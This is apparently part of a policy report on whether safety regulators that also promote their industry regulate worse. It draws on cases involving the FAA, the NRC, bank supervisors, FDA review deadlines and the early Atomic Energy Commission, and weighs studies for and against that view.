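In 1992 the FAA ordered airlines to accept approved child seats when parents had bought the child a ticket, but it declined to make the seats compulsory. The FAA's consultants estimated that compulsory seats would cost the average travelling family $185, and all families together more than $250 million in the first year (Federal Register, 1992). They found only one infant death in the previous 12 years that a seat might have prevented. The FAA concluded that compulsory seats would lead to more child deaths in transport overall and would have "societal costs in excess of the benefits".

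Peggy Gilligan, an FAA official, presented newer figures to Congress in August 1996, two months before the FAA lost its promotion duty (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *H.R. 1309, Child Safety Restraint Systems Requirement on Commercial Aircraft*, 1997). She testified that compulsory child seats would save about five infants over ten years. But if families had to pay full fare for infants, only 27 per cent would still fly, 53 per cent would stay at home and 20 per cent would travel some other way, causing about 82 extra deaths. Even if infants were charged a quarter of the full fare, there would be 17 extra deaths.

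The idea drew criticism at the hearing. Peter DeFazio, a congressman from Oregon, established that the FAA's study had cost $190,000 and surveyed no passengers. Barry Sweedler of the NTSB argued that airlines would cut infant fares rather than lose whole families to driving. Jim Lightfoot, who had introduced the bill to make seats compulsory, suspected that life rafts and life vests would fail the same test. Gilligan replied that most safety rules add only cents to a ticket, so they don't deter anyone from flying. Congress had also told the FAA to count road deaths in its study, though she said the agency would have done so anyway.

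After losing its promotion duty, the FAA reversed its position and announced in December 1999 that it would require infant seats. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, attacked the decision in *Institute Attacks FAA Child Restraint Mandate As Deadly*, claiming that it might save one or two lives a decade in the air but cause up to a dozen deaths a year on the roads. The FAA was still drafting the rule in November 2001, when a spokeswoman told HealthDay (2001) that most major airlines now offered discounts of up to 50 per cent on infants' tickets.

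In 2005 the FAA changed its mind again and dropped the plan, giving the same reason in *Child Restraint Systems* (2005) that Gilligan had given nine years earlier. A 1999 Department of Transportation study had assumed, more cautiously, that many families would cancel a long trip or take a shorter one instead of driving the whole way, and had still found a net increase in deaths. Most of the roughly 150 people and groups who commented wanted compulsory seats, but the FAA answered that none of them had supplied data to convince it that the rule would not increase deaths overall.

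The calculation is easiest to follow in the FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011), which covers ten years of travel:

1. The average group flying with an infant has 3.2 people, including the infant. Buying one more ticket would raise its fares by 45 per cent.
2. About 11.3 million of 80 million such family trips, or 14 per cent, would move to the roads.
3. Those families would drive 6.4 billion miles.
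4. At 11.3 deaths per billion miles, a rate that allows for parents being careful drivers, 72 people would die.

By comparison, the FAA expected the rule to save at most one infant every 10 to 15 years. It found that seats would have saved three infants in the previous 32 years, none of them since 1994.

The weak point in the FAA's analysis is its estimate of how many families would drive. It assumed that a third would do so on trips under 500 miles, partly because 95 per cent of travellers already go by road at those distances. But parents who fly that far with a baby probably have some reason for not driving. The FAA's conclusion would still hold if far fewer than a third drove. Using its other figures, compulsory seats would cause more deaths than they prevented if just one family in 500 switched to the road.

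The NTSB looked for evidence in periods when many people had stopped flying. Passenger numbers fell by 8.3 per cent between 2000 and 2002, largely because of the September 2001 attacks, but deaths of children under five in road vehicles fell from 539 to 472. This is weak evidence against the FAA's prediction. The NTSB itself credits child seats in cars with much of the improvement, which could have hidden any effect from extra driving. The FAA's prediction also comes to only about seven extra deaths a year, far too few to notice when more than 30,000 people a year were dying in cars and light trucks.

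Paediatricians at two universities, who had no duty to promote the airline industry, agreed with the FAA. They found that requiring infant safety seats on planes would probably cause more deaths than it prevented (UCSF, *Airline infant safety seat rule could cause more deaths than it prevents*, 2003). They also calculated that if nobody switched to driving and each infant's ticket cost $200, the rule would cost about $1.3 billion for every death it prevented.

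The FAA's 1995 report to Congress listed the effect on airline profits among its premises, according to the NTSB, but the 2011 update relied only on ticket prices and the danger of driving. It is hard to tell how much profits mattered before the update. The airlines' own association supported compulsory seats in 1992, but in 1994 the Los Angeles Times' *Car Seats Don't Earn Their Wings* described the industry as resisting them.

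Some people still suspect that money decides the matter, decades after the promotion duty ended. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight, and a mother who had been holding her son thought for a while that he had gone through the hole, though he survived. After the accident, the crash investigator Anthony Brickhouse told CNN (2025) that the FAA weighs financial effects as well as safety, and advised anyone puzzled by its decisions to "follow the money". The FAA's spokesperson responded with the agency's usual argument about driving.

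In its final report on the accident, the NTSB asked the FAA to study restraints for children under two, according to *Flying*. In 2021 the NTSB had already asked for a study of what affects parents' decisions about using them, roughly what DeFazio wanted in 1996. Infants could still fly on laps in September 2026, when Kaufman, in *Allow Carriers on Planes*, called the FAA's policy one of his favourite examples of thoughtful rulemaking.

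### Filtered vents after Fukushima

When a reactor core melts, steam and hydrogen build up inside the containment, the structure meant to keep radioactive material in. Operators may have to open a vent to stop the containment from rupturing, which they struggled to do at Fukushima in 2011. Thirty-one American reactors had similar designs, with fairly small containments, and in March 2012 the NRC ordered their owners to install reliable vents. It treated the vents as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not consider their cost.

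An open vent releases radioactive material as well as steam. In November 2012 the NRC's staff therefore recommended requiring filters, which would trap most of the radioactive particles. They also considered a more flexible approach that would let each plant find its own way of limiting releases, which industry and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety preferred. The staff thought this approach would work but take too long, according to Kearney (2013), in *NRC Staff Recommends Filters for BWR Mark I and II Vents*.

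The staff treated filters as an upgrade beyond adequate protection, so the filters had to pass the backfit rule's cost test. The staff estimated that they would cost roughly $15 million per reactor and acknowledged that the benefits they could quantify were worth less than that. They based their case on considerations they couldn't easily give a dollar value, namely that the containment is the last barrier between a melted core and the public, and that estimates of how often it will be needed are very uncertain.

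A rough calculation shows how much that uncertainty matters. If a reactor has a one in 50,000 chance of melting down each year and will run for another 25 years, it has about a one in 2,000 chance of melting down before it closes. A $15 million filter is then worth buying only if it would prevent at least $30 billion of harm in a meltdown. But by the end of 2011, five large power reactors had melted down worldwide in about 14,500 years of combined operation, or roughly one meltdown for every 3,000 years a reactor ran. At that rate, the filter would need to prevent only about $1.8 billion of harm. American plants may well be safer than the worldwide record suggests, but nobody knew by how much.

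The commissioners had told the staff to explain in which accidents filters would help and in which they wouldn't, according to NRC slides. An NRC request shows that they also asked why the flexible approach would cover fewer kinds of accident than filters.

In March 2013 the commissioners decided against ordering filters. They instead required stronger vents that would keep working after a core had melted, according to an NRC notice. They also began work on a separate rule about retaining radioactive material, with filters as one option, according to an NRC announcement. Only Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the five-member commission, backed the staff's proposal for an immediate order, according to a campaign group's press release on Common Dreams (2013). The group complained that the decision would benefit industry financially and damage the NRC's integrity.

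Work on a separate rule ended in 2015. By then the NRC's staff had estimated that the risk to the public was far below the agency's safety goals, and the commissioners decided that the stronger vents were enough. The United States never required the filters, though several European countries had installed them long before Fukushima.

Promotion played no formal part in this. The staff, Macfarlane and her colleagues all worked under the same safety-only law, and disagreed about how much weight to give benefits they couldn't quantify. But the cost test mattered a great deal. Under the British approach, the owner of a plant would have had to show that $15 million was grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit. With the Health and Safety Executive's factor of ten for high risks, the filter in the example would need to prevent only $3 billion of harm per meltdown to be required, even with the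 lower chance of a meltdown.

### Passengers on commercial spacecraft

The FAA lost its duty to promote airlines, but its Office of Commercial Space Transportation must still "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private launches. The office also strictly limits the danger to people on the ground. A launch company must show that it expects to cause no more than one public casualty in every 10,000 launches, and the risk to any single person must be no more than one in a million.

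The FAA's commercial space office has little power to protect the people on board. In 2004 Congress barred it from making most rules about crew and passenger safety for eight years, so that companies could try different designs before the government settled on requirements. Congress has since extended this "learning period" several times, and under the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 it expires on 1 January 2028. Until then the office can restrict a design or practice only after it has caused a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. Companies must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and passengers must give written consent.

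The argument for waiting is that there have been few flights to learn from, early rules might force everyone to copy a design that turns out to be second best, and passengers know they are taking a risk. The argument against is that the office cannot deal with a danger until somebody is hurt or nearly hurt, even if its engineers have already spotted it.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the two jobs in 2006 and found no evidence that promotion had interfered with safety. Promotion then consisted mainly of activities such as sponsoring an annual conference and publishing industry studies. But the auditors warned that a conflict could develop as the industry grew, and repeated the warning in later testimony to Congress.

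In 2014, SpaceShipTwo, an experimental craft built to carry tourists, broke up during a test flight after the co-pilot unlocked part of its tail too early. The co-pilot died, and the pilot was badly hurt. The NTSB found that the builder hadn't considered that a single mistake by a pilot could destroy the vehicle. The FAA had waived its requirement to analyse the hazards of human and software error. The NTSB also found that pressure to approve permits within 120 days, and poor communication between the FAA's engineers and the builder's, had made it harder to review the design properly.

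This looks like the neglect that the multitask model predicts, since meeting a 120-day deadline is much easier to measure than the quality of a review. But Congress set the deadline, and it could set one for a regulator with no promotion duty too. The NTSB also blamed the lack of a clear line between the office's job of protecting the public and the success of the flight, which wasn't its responsibility. The missing passenger rules can't show how the office balances safety against growth either, because Congress made that choice for it.

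### Mandate, cost test and burden of proof

These three cases illustrate how mandates and cost tests can affect decisions, but not how often they do. All three are American and controversial, and in each the government ended up without the stricter rule.

Infant seats are the only case here in which the regulator's mandate changed while the question stayed the same. The FAA lost its duty to promote aviation in 1996. If that duty had been the reason it refused to require infant seats, one might expect it to have required them afterwards. It did begin to do so, and someone who favours separation could reasonably cite that. But airlines had begun offering large discounts on infants' tickets in 1997, which weakened the objection about cost, and the FAA later abandoned the plan, still without a duty to promote. The mandate probably made little difference in this case. For spacecraft, the promotion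 duty and the ban on passenger rules both work against restrictive rules, so there is no way to tell how the office would behave with only one of them.

The nuclear case shows the effect of the cost test more clearly. Within about a year, the same commission, with the same purpose, ordered vents without considering their cost and declined to order filters, whose benefits had to justify their cost.

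The regulators also differed in which harms they could count. The FAA counted deaths on roads, which it does not regulate. Before Congress told the NRC in 2024 to update its mission statement, the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, wanted the NRC to similarly consider that if it refused to license a reactor, a fossil-fuel plant might be built on the site instead, and its pollution would harm people. The NRC's lawyers rejected this idea. Ezell, Gamin and colleagues (2024), in *Mission Statement Update Options Pursuant to Subsection 501(a) of the ADVANCE Act*, concluded that the NRC has no authority to consider such wider costs and benefits when it decides whether a reactor is safe enough.

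A legislature worried about wrongful restrictions could therefore let a safety regulator count the dangers that a restriction would expose people to, without asking it to promote anything. The regulator would still leave out some of the lost benefits, because it could count a death on the motorway but not a cancelled holiday or a higher electricity bill.

Finally, regulatory systems differ in who bears the burden of proof. A British employer has to prove that a precaution is grossly disproportionate, while the NRC has to prove that an upgrade is worth its cost. In 2005 the FAA expected supporters of infant seats to show that the rule would not lead to more deaths. The burden may not matter much when the evidence is good, but evidence about rare disasters is nearly always poor, so whoever has to prove their case will usually lose. Changing who bears the burden could affect more decisions than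 adding or removing a duty to promote.

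## Statistical comparisons of agencies and supervisors

Critics may be able to answer a single case, such as infant seats, with another that points the other way. Statistics on hundreds of programmes or thousands of bank examinations are harder to use selectively, but researchers who compare very different agencies can seldom measure how strict each one is. The largest study of American agencies measures how well they met their goals. Narrower studies of bank supervision and drug approval come closer to showing whether regulators were too lenient or too slow.

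### Scores for 144 agencies

Between 2002 and 2008, President George W. Bush's budget office graded almost every federal programme. Half of each grade came from a results score, which measured how far the programme had met its goals. Carrigan matched 1,062 programmes to the agencies that ran them and averaged each agency's results scores, giving more weight to programmes with more money. This produced scores out of 100 for 144 agencies.

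| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Multiple-purpose regulator | 38 | 47.9 |

The multiple-purpose regulators scored 24 per cent lower than the agencies that only regulate. A book review from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the gap as 32 per cent, but that is how much higher the agencies that only regulate scored than the multiple-purpose ones.

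Carrigan then controlled for each agency's budget and either its political leaning or its department. Multiple-purpose regulators still scored about 9.5 points lower than all the other agencies taken together. He also checked whether agencies do worse whenever they combine different kinds of work. Agencies that ran research, loan or grant programmes alongside other work did not score significantly lower. The only other combination clearly associated with low scores was providing services directly to the public alongside other programmes.

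In Carrigan's scores, multiple-purpose regulators did about equally poorly on their regulatory programmes, which averaged 49.0, and their other programmes, which averaged 48.2. Agencies that spent a larger share of their money on regulation did no better or worse than the rest. These results don't fit well with the accusation, which critics often make after a disaster, that a regulator sacrificed safety to its other job. They fit the career model better than the multitask model.

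However, the scores cover only written goals that could be checked. If inspectors stopped looking for an unlikely hazard that no target mentioned, their programme's score would stay the same. The result is therefore good evidence that these agencies did not neglect regulation as a whole, but much weaker evidence that they kept watching for rare disasters.

Carrigan also used a survey of federal employees to test whether confusion about goals explained the low scores. About 29 per cent of staff at multiple-purpose regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to their agency's goals, compared with 32 per cent at the other two kinds of agency. Agencies with clearer goals tended to score better, but differences in clarity explained only part of the gap in scores.

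### What the scores leave out

The most relevant comparison, between agencies that only regulate and multiple-purpose regulators, is also the least reliable, because only 11 agencies do nothing but regulate. Their scores ranged from 40 to 93. The two groups differed by 15 points, but scores varied so widely within each that the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 point to about 30. Carrigan avoided relying on so few agencies by grouping them with the 95 that don't regulate, so his main estimate mostly compares regulators with non-regulators.

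Agencies also helped set the goals on which the budget office graded them, so a cautious agency could score well by setting easy goals. Carrigan argues that the office's examiners had no reason to demand more of multiple-purpose regulators than of others, because they graded each programme separately. But an agency with muddled priorities may set itself poor goals, and its low score would then partly reflect bad planning.

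Politics seems to have affected the scores too. An agency with a conservative reputation scored about 11 points higher than an otherwise similar liberal one when the two were as far apart politically as the Interior and Labor Departments. That is more than the penalty for being a multiple-purpose regulator. Carrigan's estimate of that penalty accounts for agencies' political reputations, although he often had to use a department's reputation for every agency within it. A lack of effort apparently doesn't explain the liberal agencies' lower scores. *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* describes a survey in which staff at liberal agencies reported more agency effort on the exercise than staff at conservative agencies did.

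Governments also sometimes break up agencies that perform badly, which would remove some of the worst multiple-purpose regulators from the data. Carrigan points out that the remaining ones would then look better, so the real effect of combining jobs could be larger than his estimate. This bias would offset at least part of any bias from legislatures giving multiple-purpose regulators harder problems.

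The scores also don't measure strictness. A regulator could meet every target while enforcing rules that were far too weak or, as the Cato Institute's reviewer notes, while efficiently destroying an industry. Nor does the "non-regulatory" work have to be promotion, since an agency that inspected mines and also paid for mine-safety research would count as a multiple-purpose regulator. The 9.5 points are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a legislature told a safety regulator to promote its industry.

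*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) found that agencies with more programmes did worse largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or firms. Staff in that position were less sure how their work connected to the agency's goals, which helps to explain the poor results. An agency that licensed and subsidised mines would have this kind of conflict, as would most dual-mandate regulators, but one that licensed mines and paid teachers' pensions would not.

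The 2018 paper also describes risks in the usual remedies. If an agency puts one goal first, its staff may neglect the others, and if it assigns the conflicting jobs to separate internal units, those units may fail to coordinate. The risk of neglect weakens Carrigan's argument for ranking goals, which he drew from his formal model.

### The same banks under two supervisors

Agencies do such different work that nobody can be sure a better score reflects a better mandate. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying American banks, because two supervisors examine the same banks under the same rules. Bank supervisors protect savings rather than lives, but like safety inspectors, they must choose between stepping in early and letting a business carry on.

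State governments license many American banks. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining most of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The federal supervisor is either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails. Each examination produces a rating from 1, the best, to 5. A poor rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and stop it from opening branches or merging.

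*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used these rotations to compare federal and state supervisors between 1996 and 2010. Because the rotations follow a fixed schedule, a bank can't arrange to have the more lenient examiner in a bad year. If both supervisors applied the same standard, each would have made about half of the downgrades. Federal examiners made 62 per cent of them, and 69 per cent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades, so they often reversed federal downgrades. The two differed most in their ratings of a bank's management, which depend heavily on the examiner's judgement.

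When a federal supervisor was in charge, banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital against losses. Some began to adjust their accounts in the six months before federal examiners were due, which suggests the true difference in standards was larger than the ratings showed.

This could mean that state supervisors were too lenient or that federal ones were too harsh. Agarwal and colleagues offer several reasons to suspect leniency. When the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider, the bank was 40 per cent more likely to end up in serious trouble. States with wide gaps also had more bank failures, and the FDIC sold failed banks' assets there at steeper discounts. Banks under federal supervision didn't slow their lending, at least in the short run. The researchers accept that this doesn't prove that leniency caused the failures,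 and that a healthy economy should have some struggling banks, since a system in which no bank ever got into trouble would probably be refusing too many good loans.

State supervisors seem to have been lenient mainly because of the local economy. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its ratings and the federal ones was about 50 per cent wider. A similar fall in house price growth widened the gap by about 20 per cent. State supervisors apparently hesitated to crack down on banks when jobs and credit were scarce, although weak banks are most likely to fail at such times.

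Skill also mattered. States that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, gave ratings closer to the federal ones. So did states whose examiners more often went on to jobs in finance. Agarwal and colleagues interpret these moves as a sign of talent, and as evidence against the theory that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. Their reading is reasonable, but it depends heavily on one measure, which they built from online CVs.

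Agarwal and colleagues also changed their view of capture between drafts. In 2012 they attributed some of the differences between states to capture by the industry, but in 2013 they found no support for corruption as an explanation. In the later draft, they found that state supervisors were especially lenient towards large banks, which pay them higher fees. This could reflect capture, but large banks also employ more local people and are harder to examine, so the leniency could instead reflect concern for the economy or a lack of skill.

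The Conference of State Bank Supervisors objected strongly to the first draft in a letter to the researchers (CSBS 2012). It said that state and federal examiners often work together and discuss a bank's rating before either issues it, so a rating can't be attributed to only one of them. It also rejected the assumption that a harsher rating must be the right one, arguing that state supervisors understand local conditions and can often solve a problem without a downgrade.

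The point about cooperation doesn't weaken the study much. If examiners discuss their ratings beforehand, the ratings should become more alike, so the measured gap would be smaller than if the two sides worked alone. The point about harshness is more serious, because forcing a bank to recognise all its losses in a recession might hurt borrowers for years, and the study's test of lending covers only the short periods between examinations.

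State supervisors worked under laws that, according to CSBS, were meant to keep banks "safe and sound", but they still became more lenient when the local economy was weak. A regulator may therefore give weight to growth even if no one has told it to. Sharing the work with a stricter federal regulator did not fully correct for this. Before state and federal examiners began taking turns, federal examiners typically visited each bank every year, so banks always had to satisfy the stricter supervisor. After the rotations began, state-licensed banks received better ratings and held slightly less capital than similar nationally licensed banks.

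### Drugs approved against the clock

In 1991 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can go on sale, took an average of 33 months to review a new drug. Patients and drug companies complained, and in 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for which the agency accepted deadlines. By 2001 the average had fallen to 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

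The FDA had six months to review drugs that promised a major improvement and twelve months, later cut to ten, to review others. It aimed to meet these deadlines for nine drugs out of ten, and could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it fell short. A deadline differs from a duty to promote an industry, but it gives officials a similar reason to worry about delay. It is also easier to study, because researchers can see exactly when it takes effect.

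The deadlines clearly changed the timing of FDA decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,034 drugs approved since 1950. Once the six-month deadline applied, a drug still under review was about eight times more likely to be approved in the sixth month than in the fourth. By the eighth month, its chances had fallen by a factor of nearly twelve. This pattern did not appear before 1992. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the rush of approvals moved with it.

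It is much less clear whether the rush made drugs more dangerous. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that 14 per cent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs. A severe problem meant the drug left the market for safety reasons or had to carry a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

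The FDA immediately disputed these figures. In its own count, drugs approved close to a deadline had been withdrawn somewhat more often than others, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said the agency could always refuse a drug if it had doubts about safety. Her deputy, Douglas Throckmorton, said the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. But the Harvard researchers put fewer than a third of drugs in that group, so the two sides evidently also disagreed about which approvals were close to a deadline.

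Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in his corrected figures, 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others. That is roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed warnings or dates could change the result a great deal.

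The 2011 study, which covered drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, reached a similar conclusion. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and about 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. But *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, argued that this study also contained errors and omitted other obvious influences on drug safety. When they corrected the data and added those influences, the link was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so both sides had a stake in the result.

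Differences in how difficult the drugs were to review can't easily explain the whole pattern. A drug that raises difficult questions takes longer to review, so it is more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause problems later. But the comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, which took even longer. Carpenter and colleagues also compared the rushed drugs with drugs that had spent a similar time under review before deadlines existed, and again found more problems among the rushed ones.

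The measures of harm are imperfect too. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* points out that withdrawals are rare and don't depend only on how safe a drug is. A new warning doesn't prove that the FDA should have refused the drug, since many dangerous medicines are worth having if doctors know the risks. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that officials in a hurry skimp on the last stage of a review, when they decide what the label should say. If so, the result may often be a bad label on a good drug, which is much less serious than a wrongful approval.

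Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines could save lives overall even if haste causes harm. If a deadline brings 100 drugs to patients a year sooner, and each prevents 20 deaths a year, it saves 2,000 lives. If haste also leads the agency to approve two drugs that each kill 500 people, the deadline still saves 1,000 lives on balance. With five such drugs, it causes 500 more deaths than it prevents. We therefore can't determine whether a deadline saves lives overall just by counting dangerous drugs.

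Carpenter's team suggested hiring more reviewers and relying less on deadlines, which they thought would make reviews just as efficient without the added danger, according to Psychiatric Times. The same remedy might help a regulator under pressure to promote an industry, because extra staff can shorten the queue without giving reviewers a reason to overlook problems.

### Drugs that came late or never

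In the 1950s the FDA approved most new drugs within a few months (Harvard Gazette, 2008). Reviews grew longer after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under existing law, but Congress tightened that law in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also could no longer start selling a drug because the FDA had failed to object in time.

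According to a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, strict approval can hurt patients in two ways. They wait longer for drugs that are eventually approved, and companies develop fewer drugs because approval is expensive.

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), by the economist Sam Peltzman, is the best-known attempt to count the missing drugs. Peltzman used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the 1962 law, and compared this with the actual number. New drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16, and he attributed almost all of the fall to the law. He then looked for an offsetting benefit. If the law had kept useless drugs off the market, doctors should have been less likely to lose interest in new drugs after trying them. He found little sign of this, and concluded that the law's net cost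 to patients was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their spending on medicines.

Critics doubted that the law was to blame for so much of the decline, which had begun before 1962. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The comparison suggests that the American law made research less productive, but that something else, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, caused much of the decline.

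Peltzman's test of the law's benefits is also open to doubt, because it works only if doctors notice when a drug is useless, and that is hard when many patients get better anyway. A count of new drugs also does not measure how much patients lost. If most of the missing drugs were slight variations on existing ones, losing them mattered far less than losing a few important treatments would have.

Later economists studied the opposite change, after the 1992 deadlines and fees made approval faster. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even on extreme assumptions, they put the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons at about 56,000 years of life. The estimated benefits are much larger than the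 harms, but the two aren't measured in the same way. The benefits are economic gains converted into years of life, and the harms leave out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings.

The gains from speed must also shrink as reviews get shorter. Cutting the average review from 33 months to 19 brought drugs to patients more than a year sooner. Halving a ten-month review would bring them only five months sooner, and might force reviewers to skip important work.

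More recent work suggests that the FDA can be too strict with drugs for some diseases and too lenient with drugs for others. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates how much risk of approving a useless drug the agency should accept for different diseases. Clinical trials usually limit this risk to 2.5 per cent. The paper puts the best limit at about 24 to 28 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, and at 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly. These figures depend heavily on the values assigned to the harm from each disease and from side effects. But if they are even roughly right, telling the FDA to be faster or more careful across the board would make some of its decisions worse.

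### Leniency, competence and delay

None of this research directly compares a safety regulator that has a duty to promote its industry with one that doesn't. It does show that regulators can change how they treat firms even when their legal purpose stays the same. State bank supervisors became more lenient when unemployment rose, and the FDA hurried its decisions as deadlines approached. A government that removes a promotion duty but keeps tight deadlines, or leaves a regulator dependent on a struggling local economy, may therefore see less change than it expects.

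Incompetence can also look like leniency. An examiner who misses a bank's bad loans gives the same generous rating as one who sees them and decides to say nothing. Carrigan's multiple-purpose regulators did badly at all their work, which looks more like poor management than deliberate favouritism towards industry. If a dual-mandate regulator approves something dangerous because its staff are badly trained or unsure of their goals, removing its promotion duty may make the goals clearer but won't train the staff to find the danger. The 1992 drug law both set deadlines and paid for new reviewers, so it is hard to say how much of the extra speed came from changed incentives and how much from added resources.

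Researchers also tend to find the kind of mistake they look for. Carpenter's team counted drugs that turned out to be dangerous, and Peltzman mainly counted drugs that never reached the market. Carrigan's scores don't measure either mistake separately. Philipson's team measured both on one scale, but had to make strong assumptions about what a drug is worth.

The bank rotations come closest to a decisive experiment, in which two equally skilled teams of inspectors would take turns with the same firms and only one team would have a duty to promote the industry. Researchers would need to track both accidents and lost benefits for long enough to see rare disasters. Governments are unlikely to arrange this, but a regulator already responsible for both safety and promotion could run a simpler version. It could ask a second team, told to consider only safety, to review a random sample of its past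 decisions without knowing the outcomes.

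## Nuclear power before and after promotion was separated from safety

The United States and Japan both moved responsibility for regulating nuclear safety out of an organisation that also promoted nuclear power. The United States did this in 1975, four years before its worst reactor accident, and Japan did it in 2012, eighteen months after its worst accident. The difference in timing makes it a little easier to tell the effects of a new mandate from the effects of a disaster.

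### A promoter that also issued licences

From 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran a government monopoly on American nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress opened the field to private companies and directed the AEC to encourage them, largely because it feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would take the lead. Congress also made the AEC responsible for protecting the public from radiation. The same five commissioners therefore oversaw nuclear weapons, subsidised reactor projects and decided whether the reactors were safe.

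Walker and Wellock (2010), historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the AEC wanted rules that would protect the public without discouraging investors. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The AEC's job of promoting nuclear power also gave it a reason to be cautious, since officials knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry. But an accident seemed remote, and new projects seemed urgent because companies were slow to invest and some members of Congress wanted the government to build reactors itself.

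In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build Fermi 1, a reactor on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, designed to make more fuel than it used, and engineers had much less experience with breeders than with water-cooled reactors. The AEC's outside safety advisers concluded that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC's staff was more optimistic because the applicants had promised to carry out tests. In August the commissioners voted three to one to approve construction, on condition that the applicants resolve the safety questions before starting the reactor.

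Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but he said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told Congress that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC then refused to show the advisers' report to Michigan's governor, and offered it to its overseers in Congress only if they kept it confidential.

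The decision to grant the permit was less reckless than it sounds, because building a reactor exposes nobody to radiation until the fuel is loaded. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that the AEC must ignore what a company had already spent when the agency decided whether to let a reactor operate. Fermi 1 did eventually run, and a fault in the flow of its sodium coolant melted 2 of its 103 fuel assemblies. No radiation escaped, according to Longstreth and colleagues. We can't tell from that outcome whether the permit was a mistake, but Vance's explanation is good evidence that promotion influenced the decision.

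Congress considered separating promotion from safety regulation soon after the dispute. Staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead required a public hearing on every reactor and made the safety advisers' reports public, so the AEC could still overrule its advisers but could no longer hide their doubts. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because the same bill provided $500 million of government accident insurance for each reactor, which it badly wanted.

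### Slow permits and the emergency-cooling dispute

The AEC had a duty to promote nuclear power, but it was slow to license reactors, and one utility executive called the process a modern Spanish Inquisition. American utilities ordered 4 reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew at least sixfold while its regulatory staff grew by only half, so each employee had about four times as much to do. According to Longstreth and colleagues, the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Walker and Wellock give a smaller increase, from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970.

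Reactors were also becoming harder to review. Companies were designing plants of 1,000 megawatts when nobody had run one much larger than 200. Experts expected a small reactor's containment building to hold even if the core melted, but in 1967 an AEC task force warned that a large reactor's might not. Public safety therefore depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks.

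The AEC planned to test emergency cooling in a special reactor in Idaho. But it diverted money from that project and other safety research to developing breeder reactors, which its chairman called a national priority. The multitask model predicts this, since a new kind of reactor is a much more visible achievement than a prevented accident.

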